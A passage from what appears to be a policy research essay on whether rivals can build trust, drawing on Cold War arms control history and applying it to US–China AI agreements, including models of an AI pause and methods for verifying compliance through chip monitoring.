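The Soviet Union destroyed more than two missiles for each American one, but this was weaker evidence of peaceful intentions than it seems, because the treaty also removed the Pershings and left the larger Soviet army intact. A hostile Soviet Union might have welcomed that result, and Akhromeyev had hoped nuclear abolition would produce a similar one. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev's European Gamble* reported Western fears that the concessions were part of a plan to erode the rest of NATO's nuclear deterrent.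 Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections and his decision to give up the Oka missile were probably better evidence of his intentions, because a government that planned to cheat or attack would have had more reason to resist both.

Bowen quotes the political scientist William Wohlforth, who was struck by how many unprecedented gestures Gorbachev had to make before the Americans became less uncertain about him, and by how few gestures he needed from them.

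### The test moratorium and the troop cuts

Gorbachev's first major unilateral step had much less effect on American officials. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. It extended the halt several times, although the Americans carried out more than twenty tests during it. This closely followed Osgood's advice to announce a step publicly, invite a response and persist even if none came. The Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda. The Soviets had recently finished a series of tests and could resume at any time, and a mutual halt would have interfered with American work on new warheads.

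The moratorium had one useful effect that Gorbachev had not planned, because ending it strengthened the case for a bold offer on missiles. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, the day the Politburo agreed to separate the INF missiles from the rest of the package. Yakovlev and Shevardnadze both argued that the new tests would damage the Soviet image in Europe and that a bold offer would help repair it.

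On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever the West did, and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. This was a much stronger signal, because it reduced the forces that a hostile Soviet Union would have needed for an invasion. Douglas MacEachin, who ran Soviet analysis at the CIA, told senators that people would have called his office crazy if it had predicted such a cut a week earlier. His analysts had struggled to get others to consider a cut a tenth as large.

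An example with invented numbers shows why the test moratorium and the troop cuts could have such different effects. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that the Soviet Union is benign, and that a benign Soviet Union would certainly take either step. If a hostile one would halt tests 80% of the time, the moratorium raises the official's estimate only to 24%. If a hostile one would make the troop cuts 10% of the time, the cuts raise it to 71%. In reality, American officials had also seen the INF Treaty, the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's reforms at home by 1988, so the troop cuts were not the only reason their trust grew.

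A large cut in forces does not always persuade a rival that a country's aims have changed. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million troops. The Eisenhower administration recognised that he was going against his own generals but did not conclude that his aims had changed, partly because he was relying on nuclear missiles to replace the troops and had recently threatened West Berlin.

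Bowen argues that foreign governments look for political risk and are most likely to believe a leader's signal when it angers powerful people at home. Gorbachev took such a risk when he won his colleagues' consent to a general plan for troop cuts without telling them how large the cuts would be. But a leader who takes such risks may soon lose office. The next US president, George H. W. Bush, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, feared that hardliners would remove Gorbachev and reverse the cuts. If the official in the example sees a 40% chance that a hostile leader will take over, trust in the future Soviet government is only 43%.

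Bush and Scowcroft paused to review American policy in early 1989. In September Bush signed a directive that called for changes in the Soviet armed forces that would be very expensive to reverse. The National Security Archive (2018) describes Italian officials complaining that their public's fading sense of a Soviet threat would make it harder to maintain defence spending. By October, American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the Soviet withdrawals were going ahead as promised and would significantly weaken Soviet forces in eastern Europe. Bowen finds that Bush's view of Soviet intentions began to change only when he met Gorbachev at Malta that December.

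### The unilateral cuts of 1991

Two years later, Bush moved first. In July 1991, after nine years of negotiation, he and Gorbachev signed START, a treaty that reduced strategic weapons. In August, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and nobody could be sure who would control the thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics.

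On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield, and destroy most of them. It would also remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviets to take similar steps, and Gorbachev announced broadly matching cuts on 5 October. Bunn counts the exchange as a success for Osgood's method and calls the resulting nuclear reductions the fastest ever.

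It was an easier test of the method than Osgood had in mind, because neither government still expected the other to attack and both wanted to secure the Soviet weapons before the Soviet Union collapsed. Acting unilaterally let them avoid years of negotiation, but it gave neither side the right to inspect what the other did. American officials later said that Russia had not done everything it had promised.

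## Is agreement easier from a lead or from parity?

Governments often apply pressure to gain or widen a lead. If a lead makes a rival more willing to accept limits, that pressure may be worth the tension it causes. But if states agree more easily when they are roughly equal, the same pressure could delay an agreement.

The argument for a lead is that the trailing state has more to gain from stopping the race, because it expects to lose. It also has more to fear if the leader catches it cheating, since the leader can retaliate from a stronger position. The leader can more safely take the first risk, because it would stay ahead for a while even if its rival cheated.

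The argument for parity is that a trailing state will not agree to a freeze that makes its inferiority permanent, and would rather catch up first. The leader might accept a freeze but not an equal limit, because an equal limit would take away its advantage. When the two states are level, a freeze is also an equal limit, so they don't have to argue over which one to adopt.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to a United Nations commission. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that an international authority would own the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons. The United States would give up its own bombs in stages as the controls took effect. Baruch had added a rule that no country could use its Security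 Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons, and only then discuss enforcement. He also refused to give up the veto. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. The Americans were rapidly demobilising their army and thought they needed the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented their adoption.

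The American monopoly did not make Stalin willing to accept limits. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggests he took part in the talks largely to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American ones. The parity argument predicts this of both the trailing state and the leader.

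But Stalin might have refused at parity too. The plan would have put a major Soviet industry under foreign control and removed the veto that protected the Soviet Union from an American-led majority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that several causes could each have produced the failure. The United States also had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, so its lead was less overwhelming than the word "monopoly" suggests, and the case is a poor test of what a crushing lead could achieve. It does suggest that a lead gives little leverage over a rival that expects to erase it, and the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in 1949.

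### The strategic arms talks

The later history of missile limits is a closer comparison, because the United States proposed a freeze both when it was far ahead and when it was not. In January 1964 President Johnson suggested a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer of them, refused, but in 1972 it accepted a freeze on missile launchers.

By then the Soviet Union had caught up. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) cites an American estimate that the Soviets had 900 land-based intercontinental missile launchers in 1968 and would have between 1,100 and 1,500 by 1970. The United States had 1,054 in 1969. Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap* reported before the talks opened that American supporters of arms control thought the Soviets wanted parity so that they would not have to negotiate from weakness.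 Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, agreed that the narrower gap would make it easier to limit the arms race. He had reason to present the Soviet build-up as helpful, but the timing of the talks supports his view.

The two forces were only roughly equal. The Soviets had more launchers and bigger missiles, while the Americans had more bombers and a lead in missiles with multiple warheads. In the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), American officials expected critics to say that the freeze "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority". In Senate testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a witness said that supporters compared the agreement with the forces they expected in five years without one. Only the Soviet Union was still adding launchers, so the freeze looked better to Washington than the trend did. Whether a gap is growing or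 shrinking may therefore matter as much as its size.

The Soviets also had a motive for agreeing that fits the argument for a lead. According to the State Department's *The Soviet Perspective on SALT*, American intelligence judged in 1977 that Soviet leaders wanted the talks to secure their hard-won gains and to slow American arms programmes. They could secure their gains because they had caught up, but they wanted to slow the American programmes because they still feared American technology.

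The same talks failed to limit multiple warheads, a technology in which the Americans were well ahead. An American participant interviewed by WGBH recalled that a ban would have meant some sacrifice for the Soviets, who had not yet begun testing. That fits the parity argument, but warheads were also harder than launchers to count by satellite, so the talks might have failed on warheads because a limit would have been harder to verify.

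Satellites also complicate the comparison between 1964 and 1972, because Johnson's freeze would have required inspectors, while the later one could be verified by satellite. By 1972 each side could also destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so small differences in the number of weapons mattered less. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off at that stage, but that AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. If it has none, parity in AI could be harder to define and less reassuring.

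The leaders were different too. Brezhnev wanted an agreement more than Stalin had, and Nixon and Kissinger were willing to bypass their own negotiators. The University of Virginia Press history describes how Kissinger used a private channel to the Soviet ambassador in January 1971 to break a deadlock. Parity probably helped, but not every agreement required it. The superpowers signed the 1963 test ban when the United States was far ahead, and that treaty let both sides keep developing weapons through underground tests.

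### The footrace argument

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched some recent American ones, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue the reverse. They doubt that China had caught up, but think that if it had, both countries would have more reason to stop racing.

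They ask the reader to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles from it, may sensibly run. Two runners at the starting line would do better to cancel the race if they can.

Some invented numbers show what the argument requires. Suppose winning is worth 1, cancelling is worth 0 and losing is worth −3. A state with a probability *w* of winning can expect

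*w* − 3(1 − *w*) = 4*w* − 3

from racing. In an even race this is −1 for each side, so both prefer to cancel. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 0.6 and prefers to race, while its rival expects −2.6. The argument does not need exact parity, since both sides prefer to cancel as long as neither has more than a 75% chance of winning. But it does need losing to be worse than winning is good. If losing were worth −1, two equal rivals would be indifferent between racing and cancelling.

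The example also shows that a deal is possible even when one side leads. The two sides together expect −2 from racing, so both would gain from an agreement that gave the leader more than 0.6 and left its rival with a loss of less than 2.6. For instance, the leader might keep its advantage under a freeze or receive trade concessions. Parity matters most when such compensation is impractical or when the trailing state refuses to accept a lower status, whatever it is offered.

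Goldstein and Salib recognise that an AI race has no fixed finish line and that a bigger lead may bring a bigger prize. They consider races with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. In their example, AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20%. A state that is already ahead then has good reason to push on. But for equal rivals the next step is worth the least, and each can cancel out the other's investment by matching it.

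That conclusion depends on a small lead being worth little. But in the footrace, winning by an inch brings the whole prize, so extra effort is most valuable when the runners are level. AI could resemble the footrace if it speeds up its own development. If a lead doubled every year, a 1% lead would exceed 100% within seven years, and a state that expected this would compete hard for the first 1%.

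Racing is also wasteful when a rival can match every step, but stopping alone is still unsafe. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, fear that the other will get a head start can push two states into a race, especially when they are evenly matched. Goldstein and Salib say that equal rivals should avoid racing while cooperation remains possible, and they propose a joint laboratory that would give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time. Each government would still worry that the other secretly had a better system. Goldstein and Salib's argument gives equal rivals a reason to want an agreement, but each rival also needs enough time to respond if the other breaks it.

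### Gan's model of an AI pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much time they would have by modeling a country that leads in AI and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap, because it has less to learn from the leader as it catches up.

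In a simplified version, let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then catches a halted leader in

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

months. If diffusion at first provides about four times as much progress as the follower's own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lag. In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves, and diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress.

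Suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months. They stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so their research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that starts a secret programme 12 months into the pause faces the same gap as at the start but can do its own research twice as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6, rather than halving, because diffusion does not speed up. The leader therefore has less time to discover the programme and restart its own, even though its visible lead has not changed.

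Gan then asks whether both countries would keep to the pause. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other finds out in time and restarts. Cheating stops being attractive if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries must monitor each other more intensively to keep that chance at 32%. But neither will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

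| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Will both accept the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. Until then, the countries can sustain cooperation, though they could still race if each expects the other to. The 32% threshold is just high enough to make cheating unprofitable, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

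Gan varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never sustainable |
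| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never sustainable |
| The leader would get 60% of strategic control in a race, instead of 50% | 2.9 |

With monitoring costs halved, month 31.8 is when the rest of the 36-month pause becomes too short for the follower to catch up.

In most of these results, agreement is easier when one country has a lead. When the countries are close, a secret programme can overtake sooner, so a pause needs more monitoring and ends earlier. But a lead can also make the follower less willing to comply. If the leader would get 60% of strategic control in a race, equal restraint preserves that unequal division, so the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat. A wider technical lead would probably give the leader both more time and a larger share of control.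 Gan treats these as separate inputs, so we cannot tell from the model which effect would be stronger.

### What would a wider lead buy?

A government can try to widen its lead by restricting a rival's hardware or protecting its own algorithms from theft and imitation. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the diffusion of algorithms from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. In the simplified version of the model, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds only about 0.6 months.

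Gan does not consider the cost or feasibility of these measures. In Gan's analysis, the follower also cannot retaliate, invest more in its own chips or lose interest in an agreement. If hardware restrictions pushed the follower to build up its own research, they might eventually shorten the time the leader has to respond. Better security for algorithms seems less likely to provoke this reaction, because a country can protect its secrets without openly denying a rival something it used to buy.

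The dates are only illustrative. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan had no evidence with which to estimate how much each country values survival or control. The results are sensitive to such assumptions. The main example assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan simulates the scenario's own risks and gets 2.3% and 80%, which make cooperation sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would stay paused even if the other country cheated, so its threat to restart is not believable. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is sustainable only until month 0.1, because a pause is worth less.

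The model also assumes that a follower gains something decisive by overtaking the paused leader. In the main scenario, even a leader that restarted only after the whole pause would still be first to build AI better than human experts in every field. The follower's temporary lead matters only if it can use that lead before then, perhaps through a cyberattack or a military threat. But the reason the time to respond shrinks does not depend on the model's exact numbers. If a pause limits what countries do with their chips but not how many they have, a secret programme can move faster the later it starts.

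### Concessions that change future bargaining power

Gan's result adds to the main objection to easing technology controls early. A government can resume weapons tests if its rival takes advantage of a halt, but it cannot take back advanced chips it has sold, and the rival may use the power it gains from them to demand more in the next negotiation.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this problem as two states dividing territory. In each round, one state demands a share and the other either accepts or fights. Each state's odds in a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a state that concedes territory will be weaker in the next. It may still prefer a small loss now to a costly war, and it may make the same choice in every later round. Fearon compares this to "salami tactics", in which a rival takes a series of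 slices, each too small to fight over.

To illustrate Fearon's formulas with invented numbers, suppose each state begins with half the territory and there is one round a year. The harm a war would do to the conceding state equals the benefit of holding all the territory for a year, and that state values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit this year. The result depends on how much each extra percentage point of territory raises the other side's chance of winning a war.

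| Effect of each extra point of territory on the chance of winning | What happens to the conceding state |
|---|---|
| None | It gives up 10 points at once and then no more |
| 0.5 points | It gives up less each year, and the division approaches 70–30 |
| 1 point | It gives up one point a year and has nothing after 50 years |
| 1.5 points | It gives up more each year and has nothing after about 30 years |

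The conceding state does poorly in every case partly because the other side makes all the demands. But Fearon finds a similar pattern under many other bargaining rules. If extra territory adds little to a state's odds of winning a war, concessions tend to lead to a stable balance. If it adds a lot and the states start out unequal, the weaker one tends to be nearly eliminated.

The same uncertainty affects Goldstein and Salib's argument about momentum. If a small advantage near parity has little effect, as they assume, equal rivals gain little by racing and risk little by making small concessions on technology. If the effect is large, racing is most tempting at parity, and even a small concession could be dangerous. Nobody knows which is true of AI, but a government should not treat a small lead as decisive when deciding whether to sell chips but unimportant when deciding whether to race.

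Fearon's model may exaggerate the danger of conceding to a benign rival. It assumes that both states always want more territory and know this about each other, so a concession cannot build trust. But a benign state might stop making demands once it felt secure. A risky technology concession is also a more credible signal than a harmless one, because the state making it has more to lose.

Refusing all concessions carries risks too. Fearon finds that war becomes possible when a small change in what a state holds would cause a sudden jump in its power. The weaker state might be safe if the stronger one promised not to exploit the jump, but such a promise is hard to believe. Powell (2006) argues that the same commitment problem can lead to preventive war. Controls meant to secure a decisive lead could therefore alarm a rival, just as selling the rival a decisive technology would alarm the seller.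 The rival may expect harsher demands later and decide to resist while it still can.

A government that wants to ease tension early can start with concessions that do little for its rival's future power, such as a halt to threatening exercises or relaxed trade in ordinary goods. It can also offer access that it can later withdraw. For example, it can rent out computing power in its own data centres rather than sell chips, which the rival would keep if relations broke down. The rival could still keep any AI it had trained there, so this concession is only partly reversible.

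## Can inspection take the place of trust?

Inspection might let governments cooperate without first building trust, which is slow. Even a hostile rival has a selfish reason to comply if inspectors would catch a violation quickly and the injured state would then respond. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough, although the cost of achieving it rises as the pause goes on. On this argument, governments should spend the years before an agreement working out how to check compliance, and may not need to ease tension first.

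Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, accept that sufficient monitoring removes the need for trust. They argue that states rarely make arms control agreements with such monitoring because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show a rival how to attack the inspected state or compete with it.

### The two requirements for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and the other monitors it. A deal must meet a transparency requirement, which is that monitoring is good enough to deter secret arming. It must also meet a security requirement, which is that the monitoring state does not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal.

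The transparency requirement compares the reward for complying with the temptation to cheat. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in one round, τ the chance that monitors detect the attempt, and *k* its cost. Let *S* be what the two states together gain from the deal, and *G* how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, the deal can deter cheating when

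[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The term in square brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, because monitors spot it or because the weapon is finished. The security requirement limits what inspectors may learn. Roughly, the inspecting state's payoff from attacking, plus the other state's payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming openly, must not exceed the total value of peace.

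The following invented example shows how the requirements interact. Suppose lasting peace is worth 200 to the two states together. A conflict would give the inspecting state 100 and its rival 80, but a rival that had finished a secret weapon could expect 140. Each attempt to arm reduces the rival's payoff by 1, and payoffs in the next round count for 99.5% as much as payoffs now. Inspectors certain to detect cheating might learn nothing else of value, or they might learn enough to shift 10 (a little) or 50 (a lot) from the rival to the inspecting state in a conflict. Weaker inspection shifts proportionately less. The table gives the chance of detection in each round that would make a deal possible.

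| Chance that secret arming succeeds | Inspectors learn nothing else | They learn a little | They learn a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% or more | 18% or more | 23–30% |
| 20% | 44% or more | 50–90% | No deal |
| 30% | 79% or more | No deal | No deal |

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learn only whether a rival is complying, some level of monitoring always makes arms control work, even when the rival could quickly build a decisive weapon. But if inspections also reveal other secrets, a weapon that a state can build quickly is harder to control for two reasons. Inspections must detect more, and they must also reveal fewer of those secrets.

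### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

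Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in yards that spies could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to accept them. The Admiralty admitted that some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level" that was safe only while other countries did not know about it. Khrushchev similarly feared that test-ban inspectors would discover Soviet weaknesses.

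The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the risk that inspections will expose military secrets. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, until its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would then visit American weapons plants. It later proposed regular access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were mostly worried about embarrassment.

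Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, but fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always object that inspectors might spy, and the interwar powers also disagreed about how strong Germany should be.

The cases also suggest that inspection cannot fully replace trust. A state that relies on inspection needs less trust in its rival's promises, but the inspected state still has to trust the inspectors' government not to exploit what they see. Saddam had good reason to expect that the information would be used against him. Soviet leaders accepted inspectors after they had stopped expecting an American attack. The sensor would have protected missile designs however hostile the two sides were, but better relations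 may have contributed to the Soviet change of mind.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend the theory to technologies that have both civilian and military uses, as nearly all do. They ask how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a closer look reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by these two factors and compared the results with past attempts to limit those technologies.

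| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspectors or limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone", and their main example is anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans denied that it was one but could not find an acceptable way to prove it wasn't.

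Civilian nuclear energy is just as hard to tell apart from military use, as the dispute over Iran's enrichment plants shows. But inspectors in a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West Germany worried that inspections would expose it to industrial espionage, but it also saw that they would show Moscow it was not building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI may differ from civilian AI only in its code, and a government that showed a rival that code could expose many other systems. They suggest that states regulate harmful behaviour instead of capabilities, although states could then respond only after the harm had occurred. A later response would help little if the harm were a loss of control over superintelligence. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements try to avoid the dead zone by monitoring the specialised chips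 that developers need in large numbers, because inspectors can physically count them.

### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe consider it flawed because states could not verify compliance. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

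The announcement helped produce a treaty. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it agreed to a ban on biological weapons alone. The two governments and many others signed the convention in April 1972. It had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

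The Soviet government then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

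Supporters of pressure can fairly say that the Soviet Union exploited the treaty, but it is less clear that it exploited Nixon's restraint. The Soviet programme was about forty years old by 1969, so Nixon did not cause it, and some of the people running it did not believe that the United States had ended its own. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he thought the Americans were cheating until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that an FBI deception operation may have encouraged this belief. Officials who are cheating have a motive to believe that the other side is too, but inspections would have made that belief harder to sustain.

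The lack of verification therefore did harm in both directions, though inspectors might not have solved the problem. American and British experts who visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 left convinced that the work was military. But Pasechnik had told Western intelligence what to look for, and the experts' hosts had removed much of the evidence. Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. On that view, the draft met neither of Coe and Vaynman's two requirements.

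The United States could withstand the mistake because it kept its nuclear deterrent. A state that gave up a decisive form of AI on the same terms might have nothing comparable to protect it.

### What can governments check about AI?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for countries such as the United States and China to check each other's AI work. The paper assumes that governments want an agreement and that a cheating state would have great resources.

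| Method | How ready it was |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras | Possible at once, given access |
| Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers | Well-established practice |
| Slow connections between groups of chips, so that they can run AI but not train a large model together | Minor changes to existing technology, plus access |
| A tamper-proof processor added to each chip to record or restrict its work | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
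| Repeating a sample of a data centre's work to check its records | Needs a computing facility that both sides trust |
| Testing whether a rival's AI has a particular property | Many important properties are still hard to measure |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements soon if they were willing to let inspectors in, but that most of the technical methods still needed years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, similarly finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements but that others need major investment. So the methods available now require the most access, which rivals are least likely to grant each other. Better devices could reduce the access required.

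Some companies have begun developing inspection tools. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its pilot system for re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its monitoring methods and publish the results, including the failures. Amodo sells hardware engineering and has an interest in the field's success. Also, a test on a few racks is weak evidence of how well a system would work at a site with hundreds of thousands of chips.

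Inspectors also cannot see what a government will want later. Patell and Guest suggest ways to make an American promise of restraint more believable. Some could start now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American AI systems follow, or changing who may authorise the systems' use. Inspectors might confirm that such rules exist, but leaders change, and the same leader may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest therefore also look for steps that would make the promise very difficult or impossible to break, whoever is in office. The most reliable of these steps depend on technology that does not yet exist.

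### Plan A and its critics

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, proposed a US–Chinese agreement that relies almost entirely on verification. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the power use of large data centres. Each would then move its chips to sites that the other could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The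 monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion. He also wants both sides to be able to destroy data centres built after the deal if it collapses, so that a renewed race would not start with far more computing power.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that such a system still requires a great deal of trust. Each side must trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules for judging a violation and the body that settles disputes. It must also trust the other not to use inspections to spy. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is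 behind schedule.

Engineers can reduce the need for some of these kinds of trust more easily than others. Many chips can already certify what software they are running, but *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that this requires trust in whoever designed and made the chip, which would be a problem for China if the maker were American. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side build its own security processor and that every device contain both and shut down if they disagree. They also suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one of them would be 63%. If it had tampered with 100, the chance would be only about 10%, and a thief might need just one compromised device to steal a powerful model.

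No device can find an undeclared data centre. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring declared sites, concedes that this problem is more political than technical. Plan A argues that the undeclared chips would be too few to matter for years. That seems reasonable until the better algorithms that Rendall and colleagues expect make even a small number of chips matter.

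Detection also deters violations only if a response follows. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The US response to the Soviet anthrax leak fits this argument, since the United States raised its suspicions but stayed in the convention. Staying may still have been sensible, because leaving would not have stopped the Soviet programme.

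Friedman objects more broadly that inspection cannot make an unattractive bargain acceptable. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up, which could make it unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved the American lead could look like containment to Beijing. The project's members put the chance of something like Plan A at 3% to 20%, depending on the member and the source. By Friedman's account, they see a 48% chance that an agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

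### What can begin before relations improve?

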